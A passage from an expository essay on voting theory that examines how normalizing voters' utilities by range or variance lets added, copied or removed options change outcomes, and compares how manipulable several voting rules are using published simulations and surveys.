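| Eli | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Fay | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A now wins, although D comes last and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Eli and Fay like D less than A, so D is now at the bottom of their scales and A moves up to 0.6. This shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 to 0.4 for each of them. Dina's gap is still 1 because she ranks D between A and B. A therefore leads B by 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2.

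### Which options help whom

Let R be the distance between a person's best and worst utilities on the menu. A's lead over B is

the sum, over everyone, of (u_A − u_B) / R.

A new option doesn't affect u_A or u_B. It increases R for anyone who likes it more than every other option, or less than every other option, and leaves R unchanged for everyone else. Eli's R grows from 4 to 10, so his influence over the choice between A and B shrinks to 40 percent of its previous level. A new option can't give anyone more influence over the choice between old options or change which of them they prefer. It helps A against B if B's supporters lose more influence than A's supporters do.

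D would not have worked if Dina had hated it too. If she valued it at −10, her gap between A and B would shrink to 0.5, and B would win by 2.5 to 2.2. The organizer needs an option that the other side hates and the organizer's side doesn't mind.

The larger the majority for B, the worse D must be for A to win. With two people against one, A wins only if the scaled gap between B and A is below 1/2 for each of B's supporters, so they must place D further below A than A is below B. If 60 people out of 100 prefer B, those 60 must place D more than half as far below A as A is below B. A single person could defeat 99 others, but the 99 would have to place D more than 98 times as far below A as A is below B.

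Banning dominated options would not fully protect the council. The ban would exclude D, since all three people prefer A to it. But if Dina valued D at 11 instead of 5, no option would dominate D, and A would still win, by 2.11 to 2.

An option can also stretch people's scales from the top. If Eli and Fay both loved D, they would have less influence over A and B, but D would get a full point from each of them and win. This method works better when only some of B's supporters love the new option. Menton gives an example with 15 voters, whose normalized scores run from 0 to 2:

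| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 8 |

X wins. If the organizer removes Z, Y becomes the favorite of the last four voters and gets 2 points from each of them instead of 1. Y then beats X 16 to 14.

Removing an option reverses the effect of adding it. It never reduces anyone's influence over the remaining options, and it increases the influence of people who had that option alone at the top or bottom of their scale. An organizer who wants Y to beat X would therefore look to remove an option that Y's supporters rate above or below all others and that X's supporters rate in the middle.

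### How hard it is to find the right menu

When there are many possible options, the organizer may struggle to work out which to add or remove. Menton compares normalized range voting with plain range voting, in which people's scores stay the same when the menu changes.

| What the organizer tries to do | Plain range voting | Normalized range voting |
|---|---|---|
| Make an option win by adding others | Impossible | Possible but NP-hard |
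| Stop an option from winning by adding others | Possible and easy | Possible but NP-hard |
| Make an option win by removing others | Possible and easy | Possible but NP-hard |
| Stop an option from winning by removing others | Impossible | Possible but NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Normalization therefore allows more kinds of interference but makes the best way to interfere harder to find.

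NP-hardness is weak protection when the menu is small. An organizer with ten possible additions has only 1,024 combinations to try, and a computer can check them all quickly. NP-hardness also describes the hardest cases, and many real ones may be easy. But the organizer needs to know people's utilities at least roughly, which may be a bigger obstacle.

Plain range voting is also less secure than the table suggests. Menton notes that voters who want maximum influence will always give their favorite the highest score and their least-liked option the lowest. These voters are normalizing their own ballots. If they revise their scores when the menu changes, Dina's organizer can use the same trick even if the council doesn't normalize the scores.

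### How Eli and Fay can respond

Eli and Fay can undo the effect of D by giving A a 0, as if they liked it no more than D. The totals are then 1 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for D, so B wins again. Either of them could do this alone, since A would then have 1.6, which is still less than B's 2. Dina can't respond, because she already gives A the highest score and B the lowest.

However, Eli and Fay can't express that they prefer A to D if they give A a 0. This is harmless as long as D has no chance of winning. But suppose two more people join the group, each with utilities of 10 for D, 2 for A and 0 for B. Honest reports then give totals of 2.6 for A, 2.5 for D and 2.0 for B. If Eli and Fay give A a 0, its total drops to 1.4 and D wins, which is the worst result for both of them.

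An organizer can exploit this fear with a misleading poll. Suppose the poll convinces Eli and Fay, in the original group of three, that the close race is between A and D. Their best reports now give 1 to both A and B, and A wins 3 to 2. Adding D does more damage than it did when they reported honestly, although D is no more popular. When voters are strategic, the effect of a new option depends on whether they think it could win.

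### Two kinds of independence

D has the same effect as the car park had on Ana and Ben's choice, and relative utilitarianism again fails independence of irrelevant options. *Arrow's Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this condition as requiring the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow's framework contains two separate requirements:

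- The group's ranking of the options on the menu must not depend on what people think of options that are not on it.
- Removing an option from the menu must not change how the group ranks the others. Peitler and Schlag call this menu independence.

Range normalization over the menu meets the first requirement. As long as D is not on the menu, the rule ignores everyone's opinion of it. But the rule violates menu independence, since adding or removing D changes how it ranks A and B. (Scaling everyone's utilities over a fixed set of possible options would do the opposite.)

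Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can meet both requirements if it also treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences and ranks lotteries by expected utility. The reason has to do with how we learn the strength of people's preferences.

### What a third option reveals

With only A and B on the menu, someone who barely prefers B looks the same as someone who strongly prefers it. Lotteries between A and B don't distinguish them, because both people want the highest chance of B.

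D makes it possible to tell them apart. Eli is indifferent between A and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of B and a 40 percent chance of D. Someone whose preference for B over A was stronger, relative to their preference for A over D, would accept a larger risk of D.

Dhillon and Mertens begin their paper with a passage from Arrow's book that makes this argument. Arrow wrote that if we want to compare people using only their preferences, "the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives must be violated". To judge that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we must know how both of them compare x and y with other options.

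Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of what independence prevents a rule from doing. Two people have opposite favorites, and both give a third option the same utility, α:

| Person | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | α |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | α |

Option h is an excellent compromise when α is close to 1 but nearly the worst outcome for both people when α is close to 0. Each person ranks the three options the same way for any α between 0 and 1, so independence requires the group's ranking to stay the same too. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so it chooses h only when α is above 0.5.

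### Additions that change nothing

Dhillon and Mertens keep a weaker form of independence, called independence of redundant options, which applies only to an option that everyone considers exactly as good as some lottery over the others. The group's ranking of the other options must not depend on what people think of the redundant one, as long as it remains redundant.

For example, suppose the organizer had added M instead of D, and everyone considered M as good as a coin toss between A and B. Dina would value M at 5, just as she valued D, but Eli and Fay would value it at 8. M would get 0.5 from each person, for a total of 1.5, and A and B would keep their totals of 1 and 2. A redundant option's total is always an average of other options' totals, so it can't beat all of them.

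Börgers and Choo explain this condition in terms of the combinations of expected utilities that lotteries can give the group's members. A redundant option adds no new combinations, so it should make no difference if only these combinations matter.

Peitler and Schlag apply independence to more additions. They call an option comparable if each person considers it as good as some lottery over the others, even if the lottery differs from person to person. Suppose Dina values N at 9, and Eli and Fay value it at 9.6. Each of them considers N as good as a 90 percent chance of their favorite and a 10 percent chance of the other option. Since they have different favorites, no single lottery matches N for all three, so N is comparable but not redundant. N wins with a total of 2.7, but it doesn't affect the scores of A and B because it lies within everyone's existing range.

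Peitler and Schlag replace menu independence with the requirement that removing comparable options does not change how the group ranks the rest. If they keep the other conditions and there are enough possible options (at least ten for three people), the only rule that satisfies all the conditions is relative utilitarianism, with utilities scaled over the menu.

The main idea of the proof is to add three imaginary options to the menu of A, B and D. Each is as good for one person as their best option on the menu, and as bad for each of the other two as their worst.

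1. If the menu contained only the imaginary options, the group would have to be indifferent among them, because nothing would distinguish one person or option from another.
2. Adding A, B and D preserves this indifference, because all three lie within everyone's range and are therefore comparable.
3. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The imaginary options can have equal totals only if Dina, Eli and Fay have equal weights.
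4. Removing the imaginary options doesn't change the weights, since A, B and D already include everyone's best and worst.

The proof shows why this weaker condition leads to range normalization in particular. Adding options is harmless exactly when it leaves everyone's best and worst utilities unchanged, so those two utilities must set the scale.

### What full independence leaves

Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's theorem would still hold if people reported utilities instead of rankings. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this using a continuity assumption, which they thought was necessary. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, report that Hylland (1980), in a comment with the same title as the 1977 paper, showed that the assumption was unnecessary.

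The theorem applies to rules that turn everyone's utility functions into a single utility function for the group. It assumes that there are at least four options and that people may have any utility function. Suppose such a rule meets two conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- For any subset of the options, the group's preferences over lotteries on that subset depend only on people's preferences over those lotteries.

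The rule must then be a dictatorship, under which the group prefers whatever one particular person prefers.

The independence condition is fairly mild. When the rule ranks A, B and D, it may use the fact that Eli values A at 60 percent of the way from D to B. But it must rank A and B as it would if they were the only options, and with only two options it can use only people's rankings. Majority voting on each pair fails because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no group utility function can represent such a cycle. The theorem rules out every other method except dictatorship.

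Brandl and Brandt find one exception, for people who divide all options into good and bad and are indifferent within each group. For these people, approval voting is the only rule that treats everyone alike and satisfies both independence and Brandl and Brandt's version of the unanimity condition. A good option is always one point above a bad one, and two options of the same kind are equal. Adding a third option can't change these differences, because it can't be better than the good options or worse than the bad ones.

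This exception does not cover everyone who casts a ballot of 0s and 1s. In a large election, strategic voters give only those scores under range normalization, but they choose which options get a 1 based on the menu. Eli, whose preferences have three levels, approves only B when the race is between A and B, but he also approves A when he fears that D might win.

Another way out is to stop requiring the group to have a utility function. Brandl and Brandt study people who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better option, however much better it is. For these preferences, only one rule treats everyone alike and satisfies both independence and Brandl and Brandt's unanimity condition. It follows the majority on each pair of options and chooses a lottery if the majorities form a cycle. In one example, 100 delegates vote on four budget proposals. The rule mixes three of them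 (one-sixth, one-sixth and two-thirds), and the mixture stays the same if the fourth is withdrawn. Dina, Eli and Fay would get B with or without D, because B beats each rival by two votes to one. But they would also get B if Eli and Fay barely preferred it and Dina hated it, because the rule ignores how strongly people feel.

### A defect or the price of measuring intensity

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls Arrow's decision to require independence "an unfortunate idea". Peitler and Schlag repeat Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under x, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x, but hardly anyone would choose it. A rule that uses only the children's rankings of x and y can't distinguish this case from one in which all five have the same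 amount at stake.

The example is a good reason to reject independence, but it doesn't support scaling utilities over the menu. If x and y are the only options, relative utilitarianism also chooses x, by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag get the right answer by adding four imaginary options, in each of which a different one of the other children dies. On a scale that includes these outcomes, one extra toy is worth almost nothing. But the rule then depends on preferences over outcomes that are not on the menu.

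Peitler and Schlag also defend menu dependence directly, using an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two. In an earlier version of their paper, they conclude that a similar violation in bargaining is "of no concern", because what is fair can depend on what is available. But the second apple changes what the guest does by taking one, because that no longer empties the bowl. Adding D doesn't change what A or B would do for Dina, Eli or Fay, so the analogy doesn't show that adding D should change the choice between A and B.

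A better defense is that D shows that Eli and Fay care less about the difference between A and B than about the difference between A and D. But this information is one-sided, because D leaves Dina's scale unchanged. Suppose a supporter of B now adds G, which Eli and Fay value at 8 and Dina at −15. Dina's gap between A and B also shrinks to 0.4, and B wins by 2.6 to 2.2. The first organizer could then add an option that Eli and Fay find even worse than D.

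Normalization is meant to stop people from escalating by reporting ever larger numbers. But if both sides can add options, they can still escalate by proposing ones that shrink each other's influence. The result then depends less on how strongly people feel about A and B than on which side can propose an option that is worse for the other.

Arrow's argument and the theorem of Kalai, Schmeidler and Hylland show that a rule can respond to intensity only if it uses comparisons with other options. They don't show that those options must come from the current menu, or that an organizer with a stake in the result should choose them. Letting the organizer's menu determine the scale is a flaw in scaling by range, not an unavoidable part of measuring intensity. Fixing the comparison options in advance would avoid that flaw, but Eli and Fay could then gain influence over the choice between A and B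 by misreporting what they think of an option that nobody can choose.

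## Copied options, variance scaling and fixed reference sets

An organizer who wants to change a result by stretching people's ranges must find a new option that some people like or dislike more than everything else on the menu. Copying an existing option is easier. A clerk could list the same playground twice, once with a red slide and once with a blue one. If nobody cares about the color, the second entry is a clone, because everyone gives it the same utility as the first.

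A clone has no effect under range normalization. Its utility already appears on each person's list, so everyone's best and worst utilities stay the same, and so do all the scores. But the mean and variance do change, because they depend on how many options have each utility.

Suppose Gus, Hana and Ivo have these utilities:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hana | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
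| Ivo | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |

The next table shows the total scores when an organizer adds copies and everyone reports honestly. A copy always gets the same score as its original.

| Scaling | Copies added | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | none | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Range | one of C | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Variance | none | 1.06 | 1.30 | −2.36 | B |
| Variance | one of C | 1.84 | 1.69 | −1.76 | A |
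| Variance | one of C, one of A | 1.45 | 1.75 | −2.32 | B |
| Sum | none | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0.33 | B |
| Sum | one of C | 1.12 | 1.38 | 0.25 | B |
| Sum | one of B | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.33 | A |

Under variance normalization, one copy of C is enough to make A win, although C comes last every time.

### Whose influence a copy raises

Under variance normalization, A's lead over B is the sum of everyone's (u_A − u_B) / sd u. Before the copy, all three people have a standard deviation of about 0.41. B wins because Hana's and Ivo's gaps of 0.55 each in favor of B add up to more than Gus's gap of 1 in favor of A. The copy lowers Gus's standard deviation to 0.35 and leaves the others' at 0.41. This increases Gus's influence by about 15 percent, and A now wins because any increase above 10 percent is enough.

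In general, suppose the menu has m options and the copied one lies z standard deviations from a person's mean. The copy multiplies that person's variance by

m/(m + 1) × (1 + z²/(m + 1)).

This is less than 1 if z² is less than 1 + 1/m. With three options, a copy raises the influence of anyone who places the original within about 1.15 standard deviations of their mean. C is at Gus's mean, but it is 1.18 standard deviations below Hana's and Ivo's, so Hana and Ivo lose a little influence.

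An organizer can therefore help someone by copying an option that is in the middle of that person's scale and near one end of their opponents' scales. Hana and Ivo can respond by copying A, the option they want to defeat, because it is close to their mean and at the top of Gus's scale. B then wins again. Both sides can keep adding copies, but each copy has less effect than the last. If only C is copied, Gus's influence rises toward a limit of about 1.55 times Hana's.

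Under sum normalization, copying an option never raises anyone's influence. The copy adds to a person's total, which shrinks their scores for everything else, most of all for people who like the copied option. Copying C reduces only Gus's influence, because Hana and Ivo give it 0. An organizer who wants A to win should copy B instead, so that Hana and Ivo spread their points over two versions of their favorite.

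### Independence of clones

Voters can split in the same way when each names a single candidate. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against one rival and nominating that rival's best friend. Tideman got 13 votes, and the two friends got 12 and 11.

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or tied with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether any given outsider wins, or whether the winner comes from the group.

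This definition uses only rankings, so it also covers options that people value very differently. In the earlier choice between A and B, Dina, Eli and Fay all ranked the added option D immediately below A, so D was a clone of A in Tideman's sense. Adding D made A win instead of B. Relative utilitarianism therefore fails this broader test, although adding an option with the same utilities as an existing one, which Tideman calls a "perfect clone", does not affect it.

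Even perfect clones can change the result if options tie. If A and C tie for first place and the council draws lots, adding a copy of C raises the chance that C or its copy wins from 1/2 to 2/3. Tideman suggests letting a randomly drawn voter break such ties, since the number of copies doesn't affect which option that voter prefers.

### One weight for all the copies

Counting options can cause problems even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider someone who is unsure which ethical theory is true. They propose putting the theories on a common scale by variance normalization and weighting each one by the probability the person gives it (their credence).

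In one example, a bystander could flick a switch to divert a runaway train. Under the Borda count, with three theories, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 to 40. If the switch can go left or right and these count as separate options, doing nothing wins by 60 to 50. Variance normalization has the same weakness. When one option is split into two, the variances of two theories rise from 54 each to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence relative to the first.

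The remedy, which *Moral Uncertainty* credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to give every option a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a measure. Writing μ(x) for the weight of option x, the mean and variance become

mean = the sum of μ(x) u(x)

variance = the sum of μ(x) (u(x) − mean)².

When an option splits into copies, the copies share its weight. If A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3 and C is then copied, B again beats A by 1.30 to 1.06, however C's third is divided between C and its copy. The weights affect only the scale, and the option with the highest total score still wins. A measure over the options also lets variance normalization handle infinitely many options, and many theories on which no option is best or worst. Range normalization can't scale such theories.

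The remedy doesn't determine the options' initial weights. Giving C half of the weight and A and B a quarter each has the same effect as adding a copy of C. If A and B have equal weights, A wins whenever C has more than about 43 percent of the total. Someone who sets the weights can therefore do everything that copying could, without changing the menu.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest an answer in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They take the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities that person would assign to facing various options before having any evidence. They reject current probabilities because these change as the person learns and makes decisions, which would change the scale. The rule could then recommend an option that the person knew they would regret choosing.

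People may have different priors, so a council would have to agree on one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this problem isn't new. If people disagree about probabilities, a group can't have coherent preferences that always respect unanimity, so anyone who adds up people's preferences already needs a single set of probabilities. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open who should supply them. Gus would want the council to believe that proposals like C come up often, while Hana and Ivo would want it to believe that they come up rarely.

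Adding options can change the variance even when none of them is a copy. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that variance normalization is sensitive to details that everyone considers irrelevant, such as the color of the ink in a proposal. Suppose a council is choosing a plan for handling applications from shops and from households, and one member cares only about households. Each plan accepts or refuses each kind. Then someone adds plans that treat household applications in blue ink differently from those in black. If the two colors are equally common, half of the plans now give this member a middling result. This halves the member's variance and raises their influence by 41 percent, while a member who cares only about shops gains no influence.

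The new plans don't affect range normalization because they don't change anyone's best or worst result. Sharing weight among copies doesn't cancel the effect, since a plan to accept one ink color and refuse the other isn't a copy of an earlier plan. A measure could cancel it only by giving these mixed plans no weight.

### Near-copies

A clerk who wants to get around a ban on copies can make the second playground slightly larger. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that properties that hold only for exact copies offer no guarantee for near-copies. Range normalization still limits the effect, because if each person's utilities for the near-copy and the original differ by at most 1 percent of that person's range, nobody's range can grow by more than 1 percent. Under variance normalization with equal weights, however, a near-copy has almost the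 same effect as an exact copy.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer want similar options to share weight according to how far apart they are, but this is difficult. Suppose a menu contains A and three near-copies of C. It seems natural that the near-copies should share the half that C would have had alone. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the same reasoning gives the third a quarter and the other two an eighth each. If all three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. The three copies can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so a tiny edit could change an option's weight considerably.

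They therefore stop requiring the group's total to stay fixed. Instead, near-copies must have nearly equal weights, and adding one must hardly affect the weights of options beyond a certain distance.

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, give a method that works for any measure of distance. The simplest version averages the weights from the following steps over all cutoffs between 0 and some limit:

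1. Link every two options whose distance is no more than the cutoff.
2. Group options that are linked to each other and have the same links to everything else.
3. Divide the weight equally among the groups, and then equally within each group.

Suppose A, B and C are all at a distance of 1 from each other, the limit is 0.5, and the organizer adds a near-copy at a distance of 0.1 from C. For one-fifth of the cutoffs, all four options are separate and each has a weight of 1/4. For the rest, C and its near-copy share a weight of 1/3. Their combined weight averages about 37 percent, compared with 50 percent if they counted as two ordinary options, so B still wins.

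More near-copies would raise C's share, but if they are all 0.1 apart, the group's share stays below 47 percent however many there are. That ceiling is above the 43 percent that A needs, so enough near-copies would still change the winner. If the limit were 1 instead of 0.5, the group's share would stay below 40 percent and B would still win.

The method therefore limits the effect of near-copies, but the result may depend on the limit and on how the council measures distance. Berriaud and colleagues leave that choice to the user and say it should be transparent and agreed upon. Calculating distances from people's reports would avoid an argument over which playgrounds are alike. But Gus gains when C and its copy count separately, so he would have a reason to report a difference between them that he doesn't see.

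### A reference set chosen before the menu

A council could choose a reference set of options in advance and set each person's scale by their best and worst utilities in that set, rather than on the current menu. Options added to the menu later would then leave everyone's influence unchanged, so the council would not need to check each new menu for copies.

If the reference set for Dina, Eli and Fay contains only A and B, adding D to the menu doesn't help A, and B still wins by 2 to 1. But nothing limits the value people can report for D. Dina, who values A at 10, B at 0 and D at 5, could claim to value D at 500. D would then get 50 points and win, giving her an outcome worth 5 to her instead of 0. The council must either cap scores for options outside the reference set or include every option it might consider in the set.

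Peitler and Schlag give an axiomatic case for the second approach. In a companion to their theorem about scaling over the menu, they require full menu independence but allow people's preferences about unavailable options to matter, unless those options are comparable to the rest. With their other conditions unchanged, the only rule that qualifies is relative utilitarianism scaled over all possible options.

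If the reference set contains D, however, A beats B by 2.2 to 2.0 even when D is not on the menu. An organizer who wants A to win can then get D into the reference set instead of proposing it. Choosing the set before anyone knows the menu makes it harder to manipulate a particular decision. But many groups have the same divisions year after year, and someone who knows those divisions could fill the set with options that one side hates and the other doesn't mind.

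Leaving out dominated options would remove some of these, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* proposes a related measure that does so. But an option stays in if even one person likes it best, as it would under a ban on dominated options from the menu.

### Broad and narrow sets

Amartya Sen called a comparison narrow if it uses only the options at hand and broad if it uses all conceivable ones. MacAskill and Ord favor broad comparisons in their 2020 article with Cotton-Barratt but tentatively favor narrow ones in their 2020 book with Bykvist.

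One argument for broad sets is consistency. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a manager must hire one of three applicants and is unsure which of three ethical views is right:

| Credence | Ranking of applicants |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 40% | C, A, B |

Suppose that under each view, the middle applicant scores halfway between the other two. Range normalization then gives C 0.55, A 0.50 and B 0.45, so the manager should hire C. If A withdraws and the manager rescales over B and C, B beats C 0.60 to 0.40.

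With only two applicants, range and variance normalization give every view the same gap between them, so the choice depends only on the manager's credences in the views. The manager should choose A over B by 70 to 30, B over C by 60 to 40, and C over A by 70 to 30. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalization of the kind they study can produce such cycles if it uses narrow sets. If A withdraws but stays in the reference set, C still beats B by 0.55 to 0.45.

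Their other argument, which they consider more important, is that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Narrow scaling can't reflect this because it gives both theories the same range in every decision.

The book's main argument for narrow sets is that people can use them. To use a broad set, the manager would have to know where each applicant stands among all possible options, which seems very difficult or impossible. The book also says that narrow sets deal better with theories that can't compare some options. The article accepts that broad sets are harder to use, but it aims to say which choice is right, not to provide a practical procedure. The difficulty of using broad sets matters more to a council than to a philosopher, because a council needs a procedure.

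The article's version of a broad set is somewhat easier to use. It averages the range or variance across the menus someone might face, weighted by prior probability, instead of scaling over all conceivable options. It also allows for theories on which an option's value depends on what else is available. A council could estimate this average from its past menus, which nobody can now change.

### Remote options

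A broad reference set can let options that nobody will ever face decide an ordinary choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who could save her family from a murderer by telling a lie. She gives 99 percent credence to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent to an absolutist theory that puts lying at the bottom of its scale.

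If a broad set gives both theories the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as the worst possible catastrophe is on the utilitarian one. A lie that would save four people, each counting as one happy life, gains about one five-billionth of the utilitarian scale, so Sophie should refuse to tell it if her credence in absolutism is more than about one in five billion. With a narrow set containing only "lie" and "don't lie", the gap between the two options would be the same size on both theories, so with 99 percent credence in utilitarianism she should lie.

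Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this case to argue against range normalization and for variance normalization, under which rare extremes have less effect. How much this helps depends on the measure. Suppose the measure puts one-millionth of its weight on the utilitarian extremes, half at each end, and the rest near the middle. Suppose also that its weight is split equally between the top and bottom of the absolutist scale. Variance normalization then gives the utilitarian theory 1,000 times as much influence, relative to the absolutist one, as range normalization does. But Sophie should still refuse to lie, because her credence in absolutism is 1 percent and any credence above about one in five million is enough.

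A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects to letting such far-fetched possibilities determine behavior and suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory. This ties the scale to small changes like those in most real decisions. But a theory that places almost no value on money would need an enormous multiplier to make a dollar worth as much as it is under the other theories. Applied to people, the same rule would favor the rich, as quadratic voting with money does.

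### Reports about options nobody can choose

*Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges that narrow sets make a rule open to tactical voting but doesn't consider this a problem for ethical theories, since a theory can't misreport its own ranking. But people can misreport theirs, and broad sets give them new opportunities to do so.

Suppose D is in the reference set, but the council can choose only A or B. Eli can again make B win by claiming that D is no worse than A. This lie could have made D win when D was on the menu, but now D can't be chosen. If Fay does the same, the result is the same as if the council had scaled utilities over A and B alone. Under variance normalization, the safest and most effective lie is to put every unavailable option halfway between A and B.

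Collecting the reports before anyone knows the menu would restore some of the risk of lying. Eli would have to consider that D might be on the menu, and that pretending not to mind it could help it win. But the council would have to ask everyone to score many options that may never come up, and lying about an option that people think unlikely to come up would still be fairly safe.

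## How often manipulation pays and how people score in practice

The examples so far used utilities that made a particular lie or menu change succeed. Simulations and surveys give some idea of how common such cases are and how people score options when given a ballot.

### How often a false report could work

In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight voting rules and counted how many were manipulable. An election is manipulable if some group of voters could, by voting falsely together, change the honest result to one they all prefer. For range voting, the program rescales each voter's honest scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, so the range voting figures apply directly to relative utilitarianism.

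To test a range voting election, the program takes each losing candidate in turn. Everyone who prefers that candidate to the winner gives the candidate 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else votes honestly. If the candidate now wins, the election is manipulable.

The next table compares range voting with plurality voting and the Hare rule (instant-runoff voting). Under the Hare rule, voters rank the candidates, and the one with the fewest first-place votes drops out in each round. In the spatial model, 99 voters and all the candidates have random positions on four issues, and voters prefer candidates who are closer to them. The survey columns use 0-to-100 ratings of politicians that the American National Election Studies collected between 1968 and 2008.

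| Candidates | Range, spatial | Plurality, spatial | Hare, spatial | Range, survey | Plurality, survey | Hare, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.9% | 21.2% | 3.1% | 58.7% | 28.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 71.6% | 42.5% | 7.0% | 80.5% | 50.5% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 84.3% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 89.1% | 62.3% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 91.7% | 73.6% | 18.5% | 92.8% | 69.6% | 22.1% |

When the program instead drew every utility independently at random, 99 percent of range voting elections with 99 voters and three candidates were manipulable. Such elections are nearly always close, so they are easy to overturn.

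A little algebra explains why range voting does so badly. Suppose B wins, a share s of the voters prefers A, and everyone else prefers B. Among B's supporters, let g be the average amount by which the honest score for B exceeds the one for A. If A's supporters all give A 1 and B 0, A overtakes B when

s > (1 − s) g.

If A has the support of 40 percent, this happens whenever g is below two-thirds. A minority can therefore defeat a majority that sees some merit in both candidates, provided no third candidate has a higher total than A.

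Manipulation works mostly by lowering the winner's score, as Ann did with B. In the spatial model with three candidates, lowering the honest winner's score to 0 was enough to change the result in 37.4 percent of elections. Raising a challenger's score to 1 was enough in only 11.8 percent, because many of the challenger's supporters had already given the challenger a 1.

These percentages measure how often a coordinated lie could succeed if nobody on the other side responded, not how often people would attempt one. Large groups are hard to organize, and in some of the elections the lie would fail if the winner's supporters exaggerated too.

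### Plain and normalized scores compared

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, ran the same kind of test on 54 rules, this time including range voting both with and without normalization. Their main data come from 610 surveys in which Germans rated politicians between 1977 and 2008. Taking every set of three politicians from each survey produced 126,637 elections. They also recorded how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating when voters were honest.

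| Rule | Manipulable | Elects the candidate with the highest total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, raw ratings | 81.9% | 100% |
| Range voting, normalized ratings | 29.7% | 95.5% |
| Approval voting | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Hare | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 51.8% |

Normalization removes almost two-thirds of the opportunities to manipulate range voting. People who rate politicians honestly often use only part of the scale, so without normalization a group can gain a lot of influence by using all of it. Normalization stretches everyone's ratings to the full scale, which leaves only the middle rating to misstate on a three-candidate ballot.

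Raw range voting scores 100 percent in the last column by definition, because the study treats the ratings as utilities comparable between people. The 95.5 percent below it means that stretching the ratings changed the winner in about one election in 22. There is reason to count those changes as mistakes only if a rating of 3 means the same from two different people.

The 29.7 percent is about half of the 58.7 percent that Green-Armytage found for the same rule and number of candidates in the American survey. The surveys cover different countries, and the American figure leaves out respondents who rated two of the candidates equally. The risk of manipulation therefore depends heavily on who is voting and how researchers treat ties. The ranking of the rules is more consistent, with Hare much less vulnerable to manipulation than range voting in both studies.

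Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, but even in these ordinary elections it picks the candidate with the highest total rating only about half the time. A rule that is hard but not impossible to manipulate can pick that candidate much more often. Green-Armytage and colleagues favor a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Hare. It is manipulable in 2.0 percent of the German elections and elects the candidate with the highest total rating in 95.2 percent. Normalized range voting elects that candidate 0.3 percentage points more often, but it is manipulable almost 28 percentage points more often.

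That comparison is unfavorable to relative utilitarianism, but it comes from electorates of about a thousand people choosing among politicians. In such electorates, the majority's choice usually also has the highest total rating. A rule that ignores intensity would do worse in a small committee where a few members have far more at stake than the rest.

### Candidates who enter or leave to change the winner

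When the options are people, they can change the menu by deciding whether to run. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that under almost every voting rule, there are preferences for which a candidate who would lose if everyone ran can get a winner they prefer by withdrawing. The result covers every rule that has no dictator and elects any candidate whom everyone ranks first. It assumes that there are at least three potential candidates, that each cares only about who wins, and that voters honestly rank those who run.

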